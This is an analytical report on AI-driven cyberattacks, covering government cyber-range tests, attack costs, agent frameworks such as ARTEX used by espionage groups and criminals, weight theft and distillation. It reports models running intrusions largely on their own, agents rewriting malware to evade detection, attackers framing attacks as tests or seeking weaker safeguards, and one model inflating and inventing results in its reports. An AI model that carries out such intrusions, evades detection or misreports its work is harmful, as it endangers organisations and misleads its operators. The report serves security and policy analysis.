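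AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public could not simply repeat the attack with the same models. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team watching it, and one of the usual Windows defences was off for technical reasons. A set-up mistake also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. Britain's NCSC warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* supports this caution, because the company saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. However, AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, and better tools or a larger budget might well have improved them.

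AISI tested only OpenAI models on Zero Energy, so there is no direct comparison with an open-weight model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result in July on The Last Ones, an easier range, but it failed every run on Zero Energy. The open-weight model Kimi K3 was well behind the leaders on The Last Ones, so it would very probably have failed on Zero Energy too.

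The NCSC expects open-weight models to match GPT-6 Astra's abilities during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the lag, taken literally, would put this between January and March 2027. The forecast assumes that open-weight developers can reproduce each new jump in ability as quickly as the last. GLM-5.3's results on separate tasks support that assumption, but its results on Irregular's long scenarios do not, and GPT-6 Astra stands out most in long attacks.

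### Why the gap looks closed on some tests and wide on others

The table compares the best results for the two kinds of model in the tests above. For CyberBench, it uses the models named in the text.

| Test | What the model has to do | Open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Security | exploit planted flaws, starting from leads | 93% | 86% |
| CyberBench | trigger or patch one flaw | 75% | 78% |
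| ExploitBench | run any code through one flaw | 0 of 41 | about 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones | complete a 32-step attack | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Irregular's scenarios | complete a multi-stage attack at least once | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 (other scenarios) |

Open-weight models do well on short tasks and badly when they have to complete a long attack on their own, largely because small differences in reliability add up over many steps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and failing any one of them ends it. A model with a 98.4% chance of success at each step would complete 60% of its runs, while one with a 93% chance would complete only 10%. On a test of single steps, the two would score 98% and 93% and look nearly equal. The 60% and 10% completion rates are close to the actual results on The Last Ones for the best closed models and Kimi K3, respectively. This calculation is only rough, because real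 steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry one.

Easy tests hide differences in another way, because a strong model can't score more than 100%. On Irregular's separate network-attack tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. On Zero Energy, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that Irregular and other testers were already building harder benchmarks by the summer. Easy tests may also explain some earlier claims that open-weight models had matched the leading ones. In June, two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Two weeks later, CAISI found that it scored well under half as high as Mythos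 Preview on ExploitBench.

How testers count success can also change the size of a gap. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, more than half of Mythos Preview's 57%, but it scored zero on the ability that matters most to an attacker. GLM-5.3 solved three scenarios out of 13, counting a scenario as solved if the model completed it at least once. That rule overstates the performance of an unreliable model, so GLM-5.3's result looks even weaker.

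Whether to test closed models with their safeguards on is harder to settle, because it depends on the question. To measure how far Chinese developers are behind OpenAI and Anthropic, the closed models should run without filters, as they did for AISI and CAISI. To judge whether a criminal gang gains anything from open weights, those models should be compared with the closed models the gang can use. For an attacker who can neither pass vetting nor beat the filters, the relevant alternative may be GPT-6 Astra, at 41% on CyberBench. In that case, Kimi K3 is a big improvement at 75%.

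The long tests are the best guide for a government that wants a model to carry out a whole attack with little help from its staff, and on those tests open-weight models were still far behind at the end of 2026. They were probably only a few months behind, or less, for a team of skilled hackers who want help with one step at a time.

### What an attack run costs

AISI calculated the cost of a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones from the developers' advertised token prices. The table also includes the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a different and harder attack. The last column shows the cost divided by the number of tokens.

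| Model | Range | Tokens | Cost of a run | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | The Last Ones | 100 million | about $85 | $0.85 |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | 100 million | about $46 | $0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | 100 million | $1.19 | $0.012 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 73.1 million | $168 | $2.30 |

These averages are far below the prices developers usually quote, such as $8 per million tokens read for Mythos 5.2, because a model in a long attack rereads the record of its earlier actions at almost every step, and providers typically charge much less for text they have just processed.

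At these prices, one Opus run costs as much as 71 DeepSeek V4-Pro runs. On narrow tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. An attacker could therefore afford to keep retrying a task that DeepSeek solves only occasionally, but extra attempts don't help if the model never gets past a certain step in a network attack.

The cost of a completed attack is therefore more informative than the cost of a run. On CyberBench, Kimi K3 used 4.66 million tokens per task at a cost of $2.13, or about $0.46 per million, so a run of 100 million tokens would cost about $46. It completed one run in ten on The Last Ones, so each success cost about $460. GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $0.70 per million tokens on CyberBench, or $70 for the same run. If it is the closed model that completed seven runs in ten, each of its successes cost about $100. On that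 assumption, Kimi K3, the open-weight model, is a third cheaper per run but more than four times as expensive per completed attack. The real figures would differ somewhat, because the two tests involve different proportions of new and repeated text and some runs end early.

Open-weight models aren't always cheaper per task either. On CyberBench, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna cost 13 cents per task, only 2 cents more than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and their scores were similar. In A Security's test, the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85 per confirmed flaw. DeepSeek cost 81 cents, but GLM-5.3, also open-weight, cost $10.49, slightly more than the cheapest closed model. A Security's figures cover only the part of its system that exploits flaws, not finding leads or coordinating the work, so a complete scan would cost more.

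Token prices also leave out the hardware an attacker has to pay for to keep others from seeing what the model is doing. A hosting company that sells tokens receives every request and can keep records or close the account. Running the model privately avoids this, but the largest models need a lot of memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At one byte each, the format CAISI used for GLM-5.2, the parameters would take up 2,800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips CAISI used, holds 141 gigabytes, so the attacker would need at least 20 of them just to load the model.

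At an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, renting 20 chips would cost $60 an hour. A private run as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy would then cost about $920, many times what the tokens would cost from a hosting company. Doing twenty runs at once on the same chips would cut this to $46 each, if the runs did not slow down. Private use therefore favours attackers with many targets. An attacker with only one target could use a smaller, weaker model instead.

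These amounts don't include the cost of the people who choose the target, check what the model is doing and use what it steals, or the cost of getting into the network. The Last Ones gives the attacker a foothold at the start, and Zero Energy did too because of the mistake in its set-up.

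## From having the tool to using it: skill, organisation and AI-run attacks

A state that has a spyware licence or a free AI model still needs people to choose targets, run the operation and interpret the information it collects. Two political scientists have argued that requirements like these determine who gains a new military capability more than access to the technology does.

Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers required a lot of both money and reorganisation, and very few navies mastered them. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, but a group has to change how it recruits and fights to adopt it. Horowitz found that young groups adopted it more readily than long-established ones such as the Provisional IRA.

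Max Smeets applies similar reasoning to hacking in *No Shortcuts* (2022). He lists five things a military cyber force needs: people, exploits, other software tools, infrastructure and an organisation that ties them together. He considers people the most important, and by people he means testers, system administrators and lawyers as well as hackers. Dozens of states have announced cyber commands, but few have a known record of operations. Smeets's argument applies less directly to spyware, because he writes mainly about forces that want to disrupt an enemy's systems, which usually takes more preparation than reading a dissident's messages.

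Some spyware customers lacked the skilled staff to use what they bought. Sudan's intelligence service paid Hacking Team €960,000, but more than a year after its server came online, its trainees still struggled to use a computer mouse. The UAE had far more money but still relied on American contractors for years before an Emirati company took over.

### What vendors and AI agents supply

Spyware vendors sell much of what Smeets says states lack. NSO's customers have little to do except choose whom to spy on and read the results, which police forces and secret services have always done.

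In Horowitz's terms, vendors turned a capability that required money and a new kind of organisation into one that requires mostly money. His theory predicts that such a capability will spread widely among states that can pay, so the rise to about 100 buying states supports the theory, even though many could never have built the tools. Organisation still affects how well a buyer does. Ethiopia's operators got the system working, but their carelessness helped researchers catch them.

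An AI agent is a model that runs commands and picks its next step from the results. It costs far less than a licence for a hacking tool and can do part of the operators' work. Recorded attacks are better evidence of how many people an agent replaces than AISI's cyber ranges, which can't show this because they test a model by itself.

### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November, called the group GTG-1002 and said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it.

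According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators built a framework that gave the model its tasks. The model then scouted networks, exploited flaws, collected passwords, moved from machine to machine, sorted the stolen data and wrote up what it had done. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people stepped in at a few decision points. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

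If people do the remaining 10–20% of the work, the same team could attack five to ten times as many targets. The real gain was probably smaller, because the model's reports contained exaggerated findings and some made-up results, and the operators had to check them by hand.

The campaign is weak evidence of what beginners could do, because this group had engineers who could build the framework and recognise a false result. A beginner might not know which reported successes to doubt. Independent analysts found the hacking tools unsophisticated and largely open source, so the group's main contribution was what Smeets would call organisation. The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, which outsiders can't check against the logs.

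### ARTEX and the attacks of autumn 2026

By the summer of 2026 attackers no longer had to build such a framework. In July someone using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing, on GitHub. In penetration testing, security staff look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with the owner's permission. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*, the user sets a target and a goal, and one model breaks the goal into objectives. Planning agents then assign the work to worker agents, which use ordinary hacking tools.

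ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects one. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. These models are cheap and show no visible resistance when the user describes the attack as a test. Autumn-27 withdrew the program in October because of the abuse, but copies were already circulating, and by late November the security company Infrawatch had found more than 130 variants.

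The table lists the best-documented attacks that used ARTEX and similar tools, and three attacks on governments. The last column is a judgement based on what each attacker is known to have done before or without AI.

| Attack | Who acted | Model | Could they have managed without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 200 organisations in at least 14 countries | Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | mostly DeepSeek, plus an unidentified commercial model | yes, against far fewer targets |
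| ConnectWise, a software company, and its customers | Storm-0940, aligned with the Chinese state | not published | yes, more slowly |
| Educational institutions in Africa and Latin America | unidentified Chinese speakers | not published | yes |
| South Korean banks | probably one Chinese speaker seeking money | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 | unclear |
| About 60 South Korean organisations | a ring led by a former penetration tester | not published | yes, more slowly |
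| French websites | unidentified, with notes in Russian | several, not named | unclear |
| European Commission | not named | not published | unknown |
| Canada's export-permit system | not named | not published | unknown |
| Britain's welfare and pensions department | not named | not published | unknown |

#### Established espionage groups

Vapor Panda began using ARTEX on 17 October and attacked its roughly 200 targets within 11 days. CrowdStrike, a security company that has tracked the group since 2021, had not seen it use AI for break-ins before. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said hacking by hand meant running up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could run more than 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026).

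Many of those commands fail, so the number of break-ins is more informative, but that number is uncertain. CrowdStrike confirms in its report that there was activity inside nine organisations, less than 5% of the targets. The company also told CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, which would be 70%, but that figure includes intrusions in which it has only moderate confidence.

The attack on a Greek government body relied on material the group already had. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the operator gave the agent a 2022 file from the body's mail server, containing authentication keys that nobody seems to have changed since. The agent used them to read mailboxes. It then got into the internal network using connection settings from one of the emails and a key that the operator said came from a May 2024 leak. A newcomer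 with the same software and model would not have had the old file or the leaked key.

CrowdStrike doesn't name the Greek body. Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* connects the case to an attack on the Greek foreign ministry. The head of the national cybersecurity authority has blamed that attack on a known Chinese group.

Money was probably no obstacle. In one intrusion the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. That would cost about $17 at DeepSeek V4-Pro's average in AISI's network test, or about $3,200 at GPT-6.2 Astra's average on Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in September Google still called the cost of premium models and computing one of the main barriers for attackers. Cheap models lower that barrier, and some criminals avoid it by breaking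 into companies' cloud accounts and running models at the victims' expense. In some of those cases the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day.

Storm-0940, also active since 2021, used ARTEX to try likely passwords on many accounts, a very old method. Between 10 and 14 October it made more than 151,000 failed attempts on 327 accounts. In several attacks it went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. According to the FBI notice, the ConnectWise compromise gave access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. Microsoft, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*, says only that the group tried to sign in to that many customers' systems and that most of the targeting failed.

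The attackers of the educational institutions used a different free framework, CyberStrikeAI, but only after breaking in by hand. They explored the network for about a day, evidently also without AI, waited two weeks and then installed the agent, which took three to four days to gain control of administrators' accounts. Kaspersky, which investigated, has not linked the attackers to a known group.

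#### Criminals

The attacker who hit South Korean banks is the best candidate for someone who could not have done so without AI. CrowdStrike thinks, with moderate confidence, that the attacker was a Chinese speaker motivated by money, and iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes the attacker as probably one person based in China. Between late September and early October, the attacker broke into several financial institutions and took data on about 67,000 people.

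Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, told The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026) that people working by hand would have needed weeks or months. His estimate is about speed, so it doesn't show whether this attacker could have done the work without AI. The attacker hit supporting systems with weaker security, such as a loan-inquiry service for brokers, rather than the banks' core systems. In one recovered session, the user asked for help with a CV that described a 26-year-old security researcher educated at a technical university in Guangzhou. If those details are true, the attacker was probably not a beginner.

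According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*, the leader of the ring that police in Seoul broke up in October had taught himself to hack and had worked as a penetration tester. The ring attacked about 90 organisations from September 2025 and used AI on 60 of them. The leader began to use AI extensively in August 2026. If all 60 AI-assisted attacks came after that, the ring went from about three victims a month to about 24. The increase was smaller if he had used AI on some targets before August.

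The ring had less success selling or ransoming the data. It stole 8.2 million records and demanded 360 million won from 38 organisations. It collected 300,000 won ($226) from one of them, less than a thousandth of what it had asked for, according to Cybernews' *South Korea hackers net $226 from extortion attempt*. AI helped with the break-ins, but the ring still recruited strangers on Telegram to phone the victims.

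In the autumn, Google found a server holding a program that compared popular web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw the patch fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google had never before seen attackers do this without a human in the loop. Exploits are one of the five things on Smeets's list, though these worked only against sites that had not installed the patch. Rohit Nambiar, who co-wrote Google's report, told iTnews that there was still no evidence of fully autonomous hacking. Both statements can be true if the program automated the break-in and people handled the rest.

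#### Attacks on governments

In November, three governments or public bodies blamed AI for attacks without naming a culprit. The European Commission detected the attack on its systems on 22 October and took several applications offline. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson called it "an AI generated cyber campaign" that used a publicly available tool. Politico identified the tool as ARTEX. The Commission had found no sign of a breach affecting its staff as a whole.

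Canada discovered on 25 November that someone had breached its online system for export permits, and restored the system three days later. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI tools had enabled an attack on Britain's welfare and pensions department that forced some services offline. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) notes that Canada did not link its case to the British attack.

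The attackers could be experienced spies, criminals or beginners. Canadian officials said many of the techniques and vulnerabilities in such attacks were well known, which suggests that AI was not strictly necessary. A government may also find it easier to blame a new technology than to admit it failed to fix a known flaw. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) lists break-ins at a US Treasury bureau and a Czech digital agency alongside these cases, but mentions no evidence of AI in either.

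### "Black October" and the debate over open models

In late October security researchers and companies disclosed so many critical flaws, including some in PHP and GitLab, that people began to call the month "Black October". PHP runs a large share of the world's websites, and GitLab hosts companies' source code. More disclosures can mean that defenders are finding flaws faster, but Google's figures also show more attacks. Attackers used 22 zero-days in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of 8 in 2025.

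Many people who tried to profit from the flaws, or at least to get attention, had no working exploit. After PHP's developers released two patches on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, and security teams had to check each one. Anybody can use a model to produce something that looks like an exploit, but recognising a real one takes a test system and some knowledge, as GTG-1002's operators had already found.

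The wave of disclosures made Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, reconsider his view of open-weight models. A few weeks earlier he had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and little had changed in the month or more that anyone had been able to download it. He expected more incidents and a faster rise in danger, but not a sudden jump.

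On 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but admitted he was nervous about it. He now thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. He still sees a large difference between technology companies working harder to protect their users and public infrastructure going down. As an example of the remaining obstacles, he cites a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to get the right people to visit the page.

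A month or so was a short time to judge GLM-5.3, because attackers also need time to adopt a model. Since he wrote, the attack in Britain has taken public services offline, which is closer to the harm he considered unlikely, though the disruption was limited. But the autumn attacks don't show he was wrong about GLM-5.3. Where investigators could identify the main model, it was DeepSeek, and most of the attacks relied on stolen passwords and unpatched systems. Attackers could exploit these without a model as good as Mythos, so withholding the strongest weights would probably not have prevented those attacks.

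### More attackers, or the same ones working faster?

The sceptical case is strongest for states. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft has named six groups that use ARTEX, four linked to China and two to North Korea. Both countries had capable hackers long before ARTEX, and Microsoft says the program introduces no new techniques. Meyers told reporters that Vapor Panda was already sophisticated and had gained the ability to attack hundreds of organisations at once, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*.

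ARTEX may be a step backwards for some kinds of spying. By default it does nothing to hide its activity, and its rapid retries stand out in a network's logs. Britain's NCSC says such frameworks "trade stealth for speed". An intelligence service that wants to read a ministry's email for years would do better with a patient human team, at least until someone builds a quieter framework.

Nambiar dismisses the activity in Google's report for a different reason, describing it as "unsophisticated skids firing into the sky to see what would happen" ("skids" are attackers with little skill). His description fits poorly with the argument that only established groups have benefited. If people with little skill carried out much of the activity and some of them broke into systems, AI has increased the number of attackers, however clumsy they were.

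The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says that criminals with few resources now run complex attacks. Neither claim rests on a well-documented case of a beginner running such an attack. The FBI's two main examples are ConnectWise, where the attacker was an established group, and the Korean banks, where the attacker may have had training.

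This evidence suggests that AI has mostly made experienced attackers faster and may have added some low-level criminals. No published case shows a government that previously lacked hackers using AI to run a hacking campaign. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because investigators would probably first record such a government as an unknown attacker, like the one in the European Commission case.

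CrowdStrike saw roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, but the increase could come from existing groups attacking more often or from new attackers. Ten groups that each went from four or five attacks to about thirteen would produce it, and so would 81 newcomers with one attack each. To show which happened, investigators would have to publish the number of separate operators and the number of attacks by each. Server counts are a poor substitute, since one operator can run several servers and defenders also install ARTEX to study it.

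The histories of people who are caught would help show how much the human's skill matters, though police tend to catch the careless. Recovered transcripts would help too. In those from Vapor Panda, the operator told the agents to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's protection, an instruction a beginner would be unlikely to give. If many other transcripts contained only a target and a goal, and the agents still got in, the human's skill would clearly matter less than Smeets believes.

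A controlled trial could directly measure how much AI agents help beginners and professionals. Researchers would ask both groups to attack the same defended network, give half of each group an agent, and record who gets in and how long it takes. Suppose beginners never succeeded without an agent but succeeded once in twenty attempts with one, while professionals succeeded equally often either way but took a tenth of the time with an agent. AI would then be increasing both the number of attackers and the speed of attacks, and the balance between these effects would depend on how many beginners want to try.

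## Licensed spyware and controlled AI weights compared

The table uses Pegasus as its example of a spyware licence. Pegasus and Mythos 5.2 customers both depend on a supplier that can cut them off, because they don't have the part that makes the product work. By contrast, someone who has downloaded Kimi K3 has the whole model.

| Property | Spyware licence | Closed model used through a service | Downloaded weights |
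|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer holds | control panel and collected data, no exploits | an account and the model's answers | a full copy of the model |
| Who runs the infrastructure | customer stores the data, vendor runs the attack and relay servers | developer or its cloud partner | the user or a hosting company |
| How use is metered | people targeted, phones infected at once, countries | tokens read and written | no meter, but the user pays for computing |
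| Who can see misuse | customer, partly the vendor, and investigators who examine phones | developer, if it keeps records | only the user or the hosting company |
| Who can revoke access, and how fast | vendor, at once | developer, at once | nobody |
| Whether a copy loses value | customer gets no copy; an exploit lasts months to about a year | customer gets no copy | yes, but slowly |

### What a supplier can see and stop

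A supplier can cut off a customer at once, but only after it notices the misuse and wants to end it. Hacking Team, by its own account, suspended Ethiopia as a customer more than half a year after Citizen Lab published evidence of attacks on journalists. A single government contract was worth a large sum to the firm. An AI company loses much less by closing one account, but it has far more accounts to watch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole keys to AI services and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

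A spyware vendor also knows its customers, because it has a few dozen of them and installs equipment on their premises. A banned AI customer can return under another name. Anthropic says the Chinese technology company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to access Claude and quickly moved to a second set when Anthropic banned the first. The identity checks for Mythos 5.2 make this harder, so access to that model is more like a spyware licence than an ordinary AI subscription.

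Downloading the weights hides a user's requests only if the user also runs the model privately. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. One of these customers, probably linked to the Chinese military, asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally in footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras. If Anthropic is right, that footage went to an American company.

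Kimi K3's custom licence might allow Moonshot to sue a company that breaks its terms, but it doesn't let Moonshot switch off a copy.

### Why a patch stops an exploit but not a model

An exploit depends on a particular flaw, so Apple's fix was enough to stop Coruna's newest entry exploit on updated iPhones.

A model's hacking skill is mostly a general ability to read code, guess where it goes wrong and test the guess. If a program contains 50 flaws that a model can find, patching one leaves 49, and the next version may add more. The patch can also help an attacker find the flaw, as it did for the program Google discovered in the autumn of 2026.

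The skill still loses value over time. Defenders with stronger models can remove many of the flaws an older model would find, and better-protected networks can stop it altogether, as Zero Energy stopped GPT-5.6 Sol. An old copy of a model will probably remain useful against neglected systems long after it stops working against well-run ones, but no one has measured how long this takes.

### Approved users and stolen accounts

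A developer can lose control of how a closed model is used without losing the weights, if an approved user misuses the model or someone takes over an approved account. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models. The attackers it caught had used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are available to the public.

This record is encouraging, but it covers a period when only about 200 organisations had access to Mythos. It also includes only misuse that Anthropic detected.

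Withholding Mythos also did not keep capable states from getting help from AI. One group in the report, whose activity matches public accounts of the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, used weaker Claude models at every stage of its operations. When a security product recognised its malware, AI agents rewrote the program until the product no longer detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic could close the group's accounts, but the group also had a copy of DarkSword, the iPhone exploit chain, that nobody could take back.

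### Stolen weights

Anyone holding a stolen copy of a closed model's weights could use it much like an open-weight model. There seems to be no public case of an outsider breaking in and stealing the weights of a leading closed model. The known leaks came from people who had been given a copy. Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Anthropic's Mythos customers can't leak the weights this way because they never receive them.

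The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no model has been stolen. A state that stole one would have good reason to keep quiet, and Trenchant took two and a half years to learn that a foreign broker had some of its code.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND listed 38 ways to attack the systems that hold weights and defined five levels of security. The highest level is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, and they thought reaching it would take years of further investment. Outsiders can't check how well any company protects its weights today.

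The size of the weights gives defenders one advantage. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held its models. Anthropic keeps the sizes of its models secret, but as an example, copying Kimi K3's 2,800 gigabytes of weights would take about two and a half days at 100 megabits per second and more than eight months at one megabit per second. Limiting transfer speeds doesn't stop an insider who can plug in a portable drive, which can hold 4,000 gigabytes.

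A thief also needs computers to run the stolen weights. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3 (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). At the illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour used earlier, 64 chips would cost $192 an hour, or about $1.7 million for a year of continuous use. An intelligence service could easily pay this, but most criminal groups would struggle to.

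### Distillation

A rival can also build an equivalent model, with or without using the closed one. Within about four months of Claude Opus 4.6's release, GLM-5.2 had reached the same level of hacking ability, although it is hard to say how much of the work behind it was independent.

Distillation originally meant training a small model on the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each possible answer. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that the term now also covers training a model on a stronger one's ordinary answers or written reasoning, and using the stronger model to grade the weaker one's work. AI companies commonly distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

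The dispute is about very large-scale distillation without permission. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot.

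Sokhansanj argues that distillation is not theft of a model. The distiller never copies the weights, and the model's answers are hard to defend as trade secrets because anyone with an account can get similar ones. Breaking a company's terms of service is generally not a computer crime in the United States, but using false identities to get around a ban might be. He said the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but in July he saw no evidence of this. Two months later, Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had extracted such reasoning from Claude. If so, the argument for trade-secret protection is stronger than he thought.

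His doubts about how much distillation contributes have held up better. In the February figures, DeepSeek had only 150,000 exchanges, compared with 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax, yet its models were among the strongest in China. Anthropic later counted 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times as many. But DeepSeek had released V4-Pro by then, so those exchanges can't explain that model's quality.

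### Did distillation make Kimi K3 uneven?

Soon after Kimi K3's launch on 16 July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports his claim that Moonshot had an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. It also reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that Kimi K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that its training data included text written by Claude, but doesn't show how much of its skill came from that text. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence for the accusation.

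Anthropic's September figures are better evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude, though Anthropic is a competitor and no outsider has checked them. They are much weaker evidence for the claim about Fable, because the customer requests that Moonshot passed on went overwhelmingly to Opus. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 came out, three in June and fifteen in July, which left little time to train on its answers.

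Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several general tests, according to The Insider, but it was much weaker at writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76% on ExploitBench, more than twice Kimi K3's score, and suggests that distillation may explain the difference. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would include plenty of ordinary programming but very little exploit code.

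This is plausible, but it is the outlet's own inference, and UK AISI and CAISI do not mention distillation in their assessment. Anthropic, by contrast, says its research indicates that a distilled model can gain dangerous hacking ability even when the collected answers contain little about hacking, because general reasoning carries over. Both claims could be partly right if some skill carries over but models learn more from direct examples.

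The results for Z.ai's models fit that middle position. GLM-5.2 failed to run arbitrary code in any ExploitBench task, though that may be because writing exploits is harder than other programming. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking problems and gave up because the filters spoiled them. It says Z.ai then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, whose safeguards Z.ai considered weaker. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits almost as often as Mythos. Z.ai presumably changed other things too, so the collected answers may have contributed little to that result.

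Training two copies of the same model, one with Claude's answers and one without, would settle how much distillation adds. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to study the question before Congress passes stronger laws.

### Whom does withholding delay?

An attacker can replace a withheld AI model through theft, distillation or independent development. Defenders look for replacements too, and they may take longer. Commey builds a mathematical model around how long each side takes.

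In the model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time. If a group's rate is λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and its chance of having a substitute within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which mean average waits of about 12.6 and 17 months. After one year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute, so withholding the AI model would have left the attackers with an advantage.

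Releasing the model most helps groups that would otherwise still be waiting for it. If having the model adds q to a group's capability, release raises the group's expected capability at time t by q × e^(−λt), where e^(−λt) is the probability that the group would still lack the model without release. After one year, the increase is 0.39q for the attackers and 0.50q for the defenders. Attackers could still gain more than defenders if they can make better use of the model.

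The rates for separate routes add up, so closing just one can make little difference. Suppose an attacker's rate is 0.1 a year for theft, 0.3 for distillation and 0.6 for a rival's release. The total is 1.0 a year, or an average wait of 12 months. Perfect protection against theft would lower the total to 0.9 and lengthen the wait by about six weeks, to 13.3 months. This calculation treats the routes as independent, but a rival may release its model sooner if distillation works.

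Commey does not conclude that a model should be released whenever attackers find substitutes faster, because amateurs, who have almost no other way to get such a model, gain nearly its full value from a release. The decision also depends on how much damage amateurs do, how well defenders use the model and how much harm comes from being unable to take the weights back.

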